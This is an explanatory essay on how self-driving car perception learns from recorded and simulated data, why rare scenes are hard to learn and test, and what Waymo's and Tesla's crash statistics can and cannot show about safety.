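# Rare scenes, simulated training data and dataset bias in self-driving perception

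## How a self-driving car learns to recognise its surroundings

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. To do this, it needs constantly updated information about its surroundings, such as where other vehicles are, which way people are walking and where the road ends. Engineers call the part of the system that turns sensor data into objects, road layout and free space *perception*. In today's cars it consists largely of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting very many adjustable numbers to examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. The examples come from recorded and simulated driving. They soon include plenty of ordinary traffic, but a sofa on the freeway or a stopped school bus with its stop arm out appears seldom or never. How a network handles such rare scenes can stay unknown for a long time, even to the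 company that built it.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and reports more than 200 million such miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Supervised driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and step in when the software errs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the best-known example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as a system designed to drive the entire trip under a driver's supervision. If the software misses a cyclist, an attentive driver brakes, and the press of the pedal may be the only trace of the mistake. Waymo argues that human supervision can hide novel situations in this way, and that a system matures only when it drives alone. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second should be treated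 with some caution because Waymo sells driverless rides.

Developers approve a system only for certain roads, weather, times and speeds, which together make up its *operational design domain*. A human driver can judge whether conditions are still within that domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a driverless car has to recognise for itself that it has left the domain, for instance in a sudden downpour on a day forecast to be sunny, and then do something reasonably safe.

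### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Three types of sensor supply most of the raw readings. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used public dataset of driving scenes, describes what each contributes. Cameras record edges, colour and light, which help to tell a person from a post, but they measure distance poorly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to locate points accurately in three dimensions, typically out to 50–150 metres, but few of those points land on a distant object. Radar reaches 200–300 metres and measures speed directly from the echo's shift in frequency, but its returns are even sparser and less exact in position. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

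Suppose a woman steps into the road a hundred metres ahead. Detection picks out the pixels or lidar points that belong to one object. Classification gives the object a type from a fixed list, such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Another step estimates its position and size, usually as a three-dimensional box. Tracking links the boxes from successive moments, which gives her speed and direction. A prediction module extends that motion a few seconds ahead, and the planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of her.

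A fatal crash shows how these steps depend on one another. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software is long out of date, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published an almost moment-by-moment account of what the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
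|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (by radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (by lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary and along the neighbouring lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
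| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar on Uber's car detected the pedestrian roughly 110 metres away, and a rough calculation from the braking limits in the NTSB's report puts the car's stopping distance at about 40 metres. But the system never classed her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class, it discarded the tracking history that showed she was moving across the road. A car does not need to brake for a stationary object beside its path or a vehicle that stays in its own lane. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when the class changes.

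In the last 1.2 seconds, planning and supervision mattered much more than perception. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause was meant to let the system verify the hazard or the operator take over, but the operator was looking down towards her phone. The record therefore contains four factors that a bare entry in a crash table would not have separated: a perception failure (the unstable class), a flaw in path prediction, a planning rule and a lapse of supervision.

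Perception errors come in three forms. A *false negative* is a real object that the system fails to report, so the planner treats the space as free. Koopman and Widen recount a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half, discarded the detected rear half and drove into it. A *false positive* is a reported object that is not there. The car brakes for nothing, which engineers call phantom braking, and may be hit from behind. Developers can reduce false positives by requiring more certainty before the car reacts, but it will then react late or not at all to some real objects. A *wrong class* is a detected object given the wrong label, and its effect depends on which two classes are confused. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at the supplier Bosch, observe that labelling a person as road is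 far more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck.

### Training on labelled examples

Most perception networks learn by supervised training (the word has nothing to do with a supervising driver). People, or other software, first label the recordings. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues had annotators go through two frames per second and give every object a box, one of 23 classes and attributes such as a pedestrian's pose. The network then produces its own answer for each example, and a formula called the *loss* turns the difference between answer and label into a number, large for a bad mistake and near zero for a good match. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average over all N examples:

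L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Each of the N training examples has a weight of 1/N in the average loss. In a set of a million examples, 999,999 might show ordinary traffic with an average loss of 0.1, while one shows a rare scene with a school bus that the network gets badly wrong, with a loss of 10. The rare scene adds only 0.00001 to an average of about 0.1, so eliminating its loss would lower the average by about as much as reducing the loss on the ordinary examples by 0.01%. A large network may still memorise that one picture, but it may not recognise another school bus seen from a different side and in different light.

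Safety engineers define risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by its severity, but as Abrecht and colleagues explain, a standard loss includes only the frequency. Developers can add severity by giving dangerous cases a larger weight or by showing them to the network more often. This helps with scenes that are scarce in the data, but not with those that are absent, because there are no examples to weight or repeat.

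Developers also split their data. They fit the network on the *training set*, compare versions and choose settings on the *validation set*, and keep the *test set* aside until the end to estimate performance on new data. In *WOD-E2E*, for example, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) divided a Waymo collection of 4,021 unusual driving segments into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. If neighbouring frames of one video are split between the training and test sets, the network is tested on near-copies of its training images and its score is too high. Some datasets therefore assign whole cities to a single set, and Xu and colleagues kept several cities for the test alone.

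Careful splitting does not fix gaps in the recordings themselves. The nuScenes scenes come from 242 kilometres of driving in Boston and Singapore. If the recording cars never encountered a certain kind of vehicle, it is missing from the training, validation and test sets alike. The network does not learn to recognise it, and this failure does not lower the test score. A test set drawn from the same recordings as the training set measures only how well the network handles similar scenes.

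### The open world

Collecting data for every situation cannot close such gaps, because nobody can list in advance everything a car could meet. Engineers call this the *open world* problem, and Abrecht and colleagues give two reasons for it. First, there are too many combinations to list. Even a single junction varies in layout, signs, traffic, light, weather, colours and textures, so a description of the operational design domain can only be coarse. Second, the world changes. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, many datasets contained none, and a network trained on those datasets would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to assign a new kind of object to one of them. Abrecht and colleagues warn that its confidence score is not the probability that it is right, because the score is calculated as if the list were complete.

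Training data can also lack variety within a familiar class. If few people in the data wear yellow, Koopman and Widen suggest, a network might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person. Under ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without a component failure, developers should find and reduce unknown dangerous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can always do this before release, because the hazards may be heavy-tailed, with very many kinds that are each very rare but together make up a substantial share of the total.

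### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a test scene contains four pedestrians and a network reports five, ranked from most to least confident: correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, 3 out of 5, or 0.6. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians found, 3 out of 4, or 0.75. If the developer raises the confidence threshold so that only the top two reports remain, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.5. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. The simplest version takes each correct report, calculates the precision of the list down to that point (1, 1 and 0.75), counts zero for the missed pedestrian and averages the four values, which gives 0.69. Benchmarks use refined versions of this calculation.

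All of this requires a rule for when a reported box is correct. The common measure is *intersection over union*, which is the overlap of the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian seen from above fills a square of 60 by 60 centimetres. A box of the right size that sits 20 centimetres to one side has an intersection over union of 0.5, and one that sits 60 centimetres off has zero, the same as no detection. For a car 4.5 metres long, an error of 60 centimetres along its length still leaves 0.76. *CenterNet3D* (2020) gives the values required on KITTI, an older benchmark, as 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. Caesar and colleagues thought this too harsh on small objects, so nuScenes instead counts a match when the centres of the two boxes lie within a set distance, and averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

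Such choices determine what a score measures. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), nuScenes evaluates pedestrian detection only up to 40 metres away. At 45 miles per hour, the speed limit on the road in Tempe, a car covers that distance in two seconds. Averages can also hide failures on small groups. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and the network misses every wheelchair user, recall for pedestrians drops by only a tenth of a percentage point.

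### Modular systems and end-to-end networks

Uber's car had a modular system, with separate components for perception, prediction and planning. Investigators could reconstruct the failure because one component passed explicit object classes and positions to the next. An *end-to-end network* learns the whole task at once, from sensor readings to steering or a planned path, and in its pure form it does not need to produce an explicit output such as "pedestrian on the left". When a car with such a network drives towards someone, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the person, misjudged their path or chose the wrong action despite correct perception and prediction.

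Developers have reasons to use end-to-end training. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate modules pass on simplified summaries and discard information the planner could have used, and that good detection scores are only weakly related to good planning. End-to-end training also needs fewer hand-made labels for the intermediate steps.

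The two designs have become more alike. Guan and colleagues stress that many systems now called end-to-end keep some internal representation of objects or occupied space, and *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes networks that learn object detection as a side task. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo presented a system that it trains as a whole but that still outputs explicit objects, with a separate layer to check each planned path. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024. Explicit objects make errors easier to find, but a correct box around a pedestrian on the screen does not prove that the steering depended on it.

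Whatever the system's design, its training examples come from three sources. *Recorded driving* is real but limited to what happened in front of the cameras. *Game-engine data* are images or sensor readings that software renders, with labels, from a hand-built 3D world. *Reconstructed or generated scenes* start from real recordings. Software either rebuilds a recording as a scene it can alter or uses recordings to train a model that produces new sensor data. In a Waymo (2026) example of this last kind, a simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then continues with generated camera and lidar images. Simulation can supply scenes that the recordings lack, but only if someone thought to build them or the generator's training data included something similar enough.

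## What a count of miles can and cannot show

The most direct way to find out whether a self-driving car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes, but serious crashes are rare. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a test fleet no better than the average human driver could easily cover tens of millions of miles without killing anyone. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its crash record was statistically meaningful evidence of its safety.

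### How far is far enough

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

The longer the fleet goes without a death, the harder this is to square with a high F. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the fleet has to drive so far that a fleet with rate F would have had at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

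n = −ln(1 − C) / F

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The distance comes from dividing about 3, the value for 95% confidence, by the human rate. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and any fleet that has a death before then has to drive further.

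Passing would also show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. The relative uncertainty of a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles at 95% confidence, but a fleet that is 20% better would pass such a test only half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

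The distances are much shorter for more common events:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

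Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. These would need 12.5 years to cover the shortest distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the longest. They concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone. Fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), a news article, reports that Waymo has about 4,000. The distances for injuries and crashes are now within reach, but most of those for deaths are not.

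### What Waymo's record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. About 242 million of these miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

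The first of these percentages rests on a small count. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, since a 95% interval around a count of three reaches only to about nine. For deaths alone, Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths.

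The benchmark needs several corrections to be fair. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Crash rates vary widely within a county, so it weights each area by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Many crashes also go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, using an estimate by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that 32% of them are not reported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

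The comparison must also count crashes the same way on both sides. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. Waymo records every crash one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the fleet look about twice as bad as it is.

The method appears in three papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One establishes the human benchmarks, and the other two apply them to Waymo's first 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles. The figures for 271 million miles are Waymo's own update, made with the same method. Electrek, a news site on electric cars, notes that Waymo employees did the company's earlier studies, so it is fair to want outside confirmation. But the underlying crash and mileage data are public, so others can repeat the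 calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a preprint submitted to a journal. Companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers therefore read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' vehicles with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard.

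That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, enough for about two crashes at the average human rate.

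The low IIHS figure for San Francisco is puzzling because Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't contradict each other. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may partly reflect inconsistency over which crashes count as reportable.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. Its crashes that set off an airbag are also down 82%, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

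Infobae reports the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million driverless miles that also used human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as a benchmark. Compared with these newer cars, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This resolves most of the complaint about old cars, though the study was still under peer review when Waymo cited it. The average still includes distracted and drunk drivers, which is appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace today's drivers, but not for judging whether the software drives better than a sober and attentive person.

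This evidence supports a low average crash rate where the fleet drives. Eric Teoh, the IIHS study's lead author, told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than humans "in the areas they operate". Two separate groups have now found a large reduction, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss it. But a crash rate averages over everything that happens on the road. It reflects planning and other drivers' mistakes as well as perception, and it depends mostly on situations that come up often.

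### The same miles, scene by scene

Waymo goes further, arguing that challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, happen regularly at its scale, and that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars handled many of them badly. This is a good argument for situations that do happen regularly. How far it extends to rare ones depends on how often they occur and how many miles the cars have driven.

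A *scene class* is a set of driving situations grouped by features that matter for safety, such as a stopped school bus with its arm out. If a car meets a particular class once per million miles, Waymo's fleet will have met it about 271 times. If the system fails in 5% of these encounters, and 1% of the failures seriously injure someone, the expected totals are about 14 failures and 0.14 serious injuries. There is then an 87% chance that nobody has been seriously hurt, and even one serious injury would not stand out in a record that already contains about three serious crashes.

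Most of the 14 failures would not appear in the crash data. If a car drives past a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, there is no crash to count. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complain that the federal crash data leave out this kind of incident. Waymo's breakdown into eleven crash types does not help much either, because the pedestrian type includes both a man on a crosswalk at noon and a woman in a wheelchair on an unlit road.

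One such weakness adds about 0.0005 serious injuries per million miles, which is small compared with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Over the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, however, it would lead to about 150,000 failures and 1,500 serious injuries.

The number of such classes matters even more, and the crash rate puts a rough limit on it. A hundred of them would already have produced about 14 serious injuries, which is hard to reconcile with three serious crashes from all causes. Ten would have produced one or two, too few to distinguish from chance. So Waymo's record puts a limit on how much harm all the unhandled scenes together can be causing at present, but it can't be used to identify those scenes or to rule out that they exist.

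For rarer classes, even the number of encounters is too small. The table gives the expected number in 271 million miles and the upper bound on the failure rate if the system handled every encounter correctly. The bound uses the same reasoning as the RAND formula, applied to encounters instead of miles. For example, after three encounters with no failures, the highest failure rate p compatible with the record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p is about 63%.

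| Average distance between encounters | Expected encounters | Chance of having met none | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 271 | practically zero | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | practically zero | 10.5% |
| 100 million miles | about 3 | 7% | 63% |
| 1 billion miles | 0.3 | 76% | none |

A system could therefore fail in more than half of its encounters with the third of these classes and still have no recorded failures. To lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 1%, the fleet would need 299 encounters without a failure, which for this class means about 30 billion miles. Nobody can do this calculation for a class that nobody has thought of, yet the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet observed, called the missing mass, may be considerable.

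These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated as if encounters were random and independent. School buses run at certain hours on school days, and developers learn much less from a hundred passes of the same bus stop than from one pass of each of a hundred stops. The calculation also requires knowing how often the cars met the class and how often they got it wrong. Developers can add encounters on a test track or in simulation, if the imitation is realistic enough, but those tests have to target the class. More ordinary driving would add encounters very slowly.

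### When old miles lose their value

Adding up miles assumes that the fleet stays the same. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that every software update or change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience. He is right in principle, but the effect depends on what changes. An update to how the car parks gives little reason to doubt earlier evidence of how well it detects cyclists. A retrained perception network, however, may improve on average and still get worse at a scene it used to handle.

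Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because smaller portions would give less statistical certainty. Recent versions make up more of the total because the fleet now drives much further. According to Infobae, about 50 million of the 271 million miles came after the company's previous safety update. Those 50 million miles alone would be enough for a meaningful comparison of injury crashes, because the benchmark predicts well over a hundred over that distance. But there would be a 61% chance that the fleet had never met a scene class that occurs once per 100 million miles. Waymo says that it tests each new version against a set of criteria before release. For rare scenes, the evidence of safety has to come mostly from these tests, because the accumulated miles include too few such scenes.

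New places raise a similar problem. The published comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo says its freeway miles are still too few, and its five areas get no appreciable snowfall. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on interstates and freeways. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it had begun testing on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. It also plans to start in London, where traffic drives on the left.

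Much of what the system learned in Phoenix, such as how people step off a kerb, will carry over to Denver. But however many miles the cars drive in Phoenix, they won't encounter a pedestrian half hidden by a snowbank. Even in a city where it already drives, a fleet can have excellent crash figures and still handle an unusual event badly. Waymo's figures show no serious-injury crash in Atlanta, but Claims Journal reports that the company suspended service there because its robotaxis struggled with floods.

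### Miles with a person watching

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but Tesla's are driven under human supervision. *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, a Tesla Mag article on the company's latest safety report, puts the total at 16.7 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) since its launch. In the most recent twelve months in North America, owners drove 9.48 billion miles with the system and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6.0 million miles. Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint. It estimates that the average American car has one per 660,000 miles, and so claims nine times fewer major collisions per mile with the system.

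The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Tesla also reports one major collision per 2.0 million miles for its own cars when they are driven manually with automatic emergency braking and other aids switched on. Compared with these cars, the advantage falls from a factor of nine to a factor of three. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports that Teslas in Australia and New Zealand had 40% fewer collisions of all kinds with FSD enabled than when driven manually, a difference of less than a factor of two.

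The senators' letter, which draws on an investigation by Reuters, makes several objections to Tesla's figures:

- Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category with many milder crashes.
- Its benchmark was the whole American fleet, which is much older than the average Tesla.
- It attributes a crash to the system only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
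- A crash violent enough to destroy the car's data connection may never reach Tesla's count.

Koopman concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's claims are so flawed that readers can learn nothing useful from them.

Tesla's published methods answer some of these objections. According to All Global News' *Tesla Safety Report*, the company includes the last five seconds to catch crashes in which the driver takes over, or the software disengages, just before impact. Five seconds probably covers most emergency takeovers, but not crashes in which the car gets into a bad position and the driver struggles with it for ten. The comparison with manually driven Teslas largely removes the objection about old cars. It also avoids the mismatch between airbags and tow trucks, because Tesla measures both sides in the same way. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, prepared for European regulators, also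 uses manually driven Teslas as its baseline. The factor of three is therefore more informative than the factor of nine, and Koopman's verdict is a little too harsh. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may well prefer to drive the awkward stretches themselves.

Outsiders have no good way to check, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive and, according to the senators' letter, Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential business information. An analyst's blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), finds in the federal reports that crashes with the system have increased faster than miles. Tesla's own figures show a slight improvement, from one major collision per 5.3 million miles in February 2026 (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2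 Billion Miles Driven*) to one per 6.0 million now.

Even with perfect records, these miles would measure the software and the driver together. If the software alone would have a major collision every 60,000 miles and drivers prevented 99 out of 100, the record would show one collision per 6 million miles. It would show the same rate if the software alone would have one every 3 million miles and drivers prevented half. Yet without a driver, the first system would have major collisions about 34 times as often as a manually driven Tesla, and the second would have them less often than a manually driven Tesla. *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (ecomento, 2026) notes that Tesla itself does not claim the system can do without a driver.

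Customers do not have to supervise Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, but comparing the service's crash rate with that of human drivers is still unfair to Tesla, in much the same way as raw federal data are unfair to Waymo. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the service had five additional crashes and a crash rate four times that of human drivers by Tesla's own numbers. Two of those crashes were contacts with fixed objects at 1 and 2 miles per hour, which few human drivers would report.

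Supervised miles are more useful as a source of examples than as proof of safety. Over 16.7 billion miles, Tesla's customers will have met a once-per-100-million-mile scene about 167 times. Each time the driver braked or steered, the car may have recorded a mistake that a developer could learn from. But these encounters are evidence about perception only if someone finds them in the recordings and works out what the network would have done had the driver not intervened.

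## Why new kinds of rare scene keep appearing

When developers find a scene that their system handles badly, they can collect examples of it and retrain the network. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that there may be far too many kinds of dangerous rare scene for this to work. If there were only a few hundred, a large fleet would soon encounter them all, and its developers could address each one.

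Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compared two possible worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise", something its developers had not thought of, once per million miles on average. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveal each kind about ten times. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman's slide describes the second world as having a heavy tail, with a question mark after the term. The question mark is justified because the arithmetic does not show which world real cars drive in.

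### Two worlds with the same surprise rate

The two invented worlds below use smaller numbers to make the comparison easier to follow. In both, a car has one surprise per 10,000 miles. The chance of not having met a given kind of surprise after n miles is again e^(−Fn), where F is now the rate of encounters with that kind per mile. The table makes the optimistic assumption that developers fix every kind of surprise they have seen and that every fix works.

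| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 1 million |
| Average distance between encounters with one kind | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in the first 10 million miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds still unseen after 10 million miles | practically none | 99.9% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | about 220 million miles | 10,010 miles |
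| Driving needed to cut the surprise rate to a tenth | 2.3 million miles | 23 billion miles |

In World A, the fleet meets nearly every kind of rare scene about ten times. In World B, almost every rare scene it meets is the first of its kind, so the car is hardly any safer after the developers fix about a thousand problems. Even over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, a fleet would meet only 2.7% of the kinds in World B.

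A mixture is more plausible than either extreme. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 kinds as common as those in World A, and the other half from 500,000 kinds as rare as those in World B. Fixes made within the first few million miles would roughly halve the surprise rate. Halving it again would take about 7 billion miles, even though developers may reasonably expect the early progress to continue. Early success at fixing rare scenes is therefore weak evidence about how many remain.

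In a talk hosted by Lex Fridman, a Waymo speaker said that after 10 million miles on public roads the company was still finding scenarios it had not seen before. In World A, new kinds of scene would have almost stopped appearing by then. The remark is therefore evidence against World A, but a new scenario is not necessarily unsafe, and we can't tell how heavy the tail is without counts.

Koopman argues in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that if the tail is heavy, driving until something fails and then fixing it may never make a car acceptably safe. The car would also have to cope with novelty and detect when it has met something unexpected. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to the search for unknown hazards under ISO 21448. With a heavy tail, finding enough of these hazards to be highly confident of safety might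 cost more than any developer could afford, even if all the known hazards were under control.

### Estimating the missing mass

Developers cannot count the kinds they have not seen, but they can estimate how often such kinds will turn up. The usual estimate of this missing mass bears the names of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a log contains n events, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

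missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

We can estimate the chance that the next event on the road will be of a new kind by removing one event from the log at random and treating it as the next event. It is new to the rest of the log only if it was the only example of its kind. The chance of picking such an event is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of events in the log. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

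After 10 million miles in World A, the log contains about 1,000 surprises, roughly ten of each kind. Most likely no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, close to the true value of 0.005%. In World B, about 999 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind that appears only once, and the estimate is 99.9%, which is correct. After only 1 million miles and 100 surprises, the estimate is already about 37% in World A and nearly 100% in World B. The overall surprise rate before any fixes is the same in both worlds.

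*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), another post on Koopman's blog, proposes a similar measure, the rate at which surprises arrive. Software engineers have long used the number of new bugs per week to judge how many remain. For a self-driving car, the post recommends counting only gaps in what the developers knew about the road, not ordinary programming mistakes. It also stresses that developers have to look for surprises, including those that did no harm, because a low rate means little if nobody investigates near misses.

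The Good-Turing estimate rests on three assumptions. The first is that events are independent. Suppose the test cars in World B drive in pairs, so that every surprise enters the log twice. A log of 1,000 entries then contains about 500 kinds, each seen twice. N₁ is zero, and so is the estimate, although 99.95% of kinds are still unseen. Developers can avoid this error by counting each incident once, but dependence is harder to correct when a fleet drives the same streets every day.

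The second assumption is that the world is stable. It no longer holds when new vehicles such as electric scooters appear, or when self-driving cars move to a city with different weather. *Surprise Metrics* notes that a rising surprise rate may mean that the software has got worse or that the road has changed.

The third assumption, that people agree on how to sort events into kinds, causes the most trouble. A log of ten surprises might contain three mattresses, two ladders, a sofa, two deer, a horse and a goat.

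| Way of sorting | Kinds in the log | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| By type of object or animal | 6 | 3 | 30% |
| By type, position, light and surroundings | 10 | 10 | 100% |

All three estimates use the same ten events. Coarse enough sorting makes World B look fully explored, and fine enough sorting makes World A look endless. For safety, two scenes should count as the same kind if training the network on one also enables it to handle the other. But that depends on the network, and nobody can tell by looking at the pictures.

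A model can seldom learn a kind of scene from one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a preprint on machine learning in general, therefore extends the Good-Turing idea from conditions absent from the data to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it also depends on how scenes are sorted into kinds.

### Ordinary things in rare combinations

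Ordinary features of traffic can combine into millions of kinds of rare scene. Suppose developers describe traffic with 100 features, such as rain, a parked van or a person carrying something, and each is present in one scene out of 20, independently of the rest. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four of these features, and any particular four occur together in one scene out of 160,000. Most combinations make no difference to how a car should drive, but if even one in a thousand does, there are nearly 4,000 rare combinations that the car needs to handle differently.

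In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a scene with a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian. Any serious training set will include all three. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A network can detect all three objects correctly without determining whether someone is holding up the sign, which is the crucial fact for the planner. High-visibility clothing or nearby roadworks would help distinguish the two cases, but the roadworks may be out of sight round the corner.

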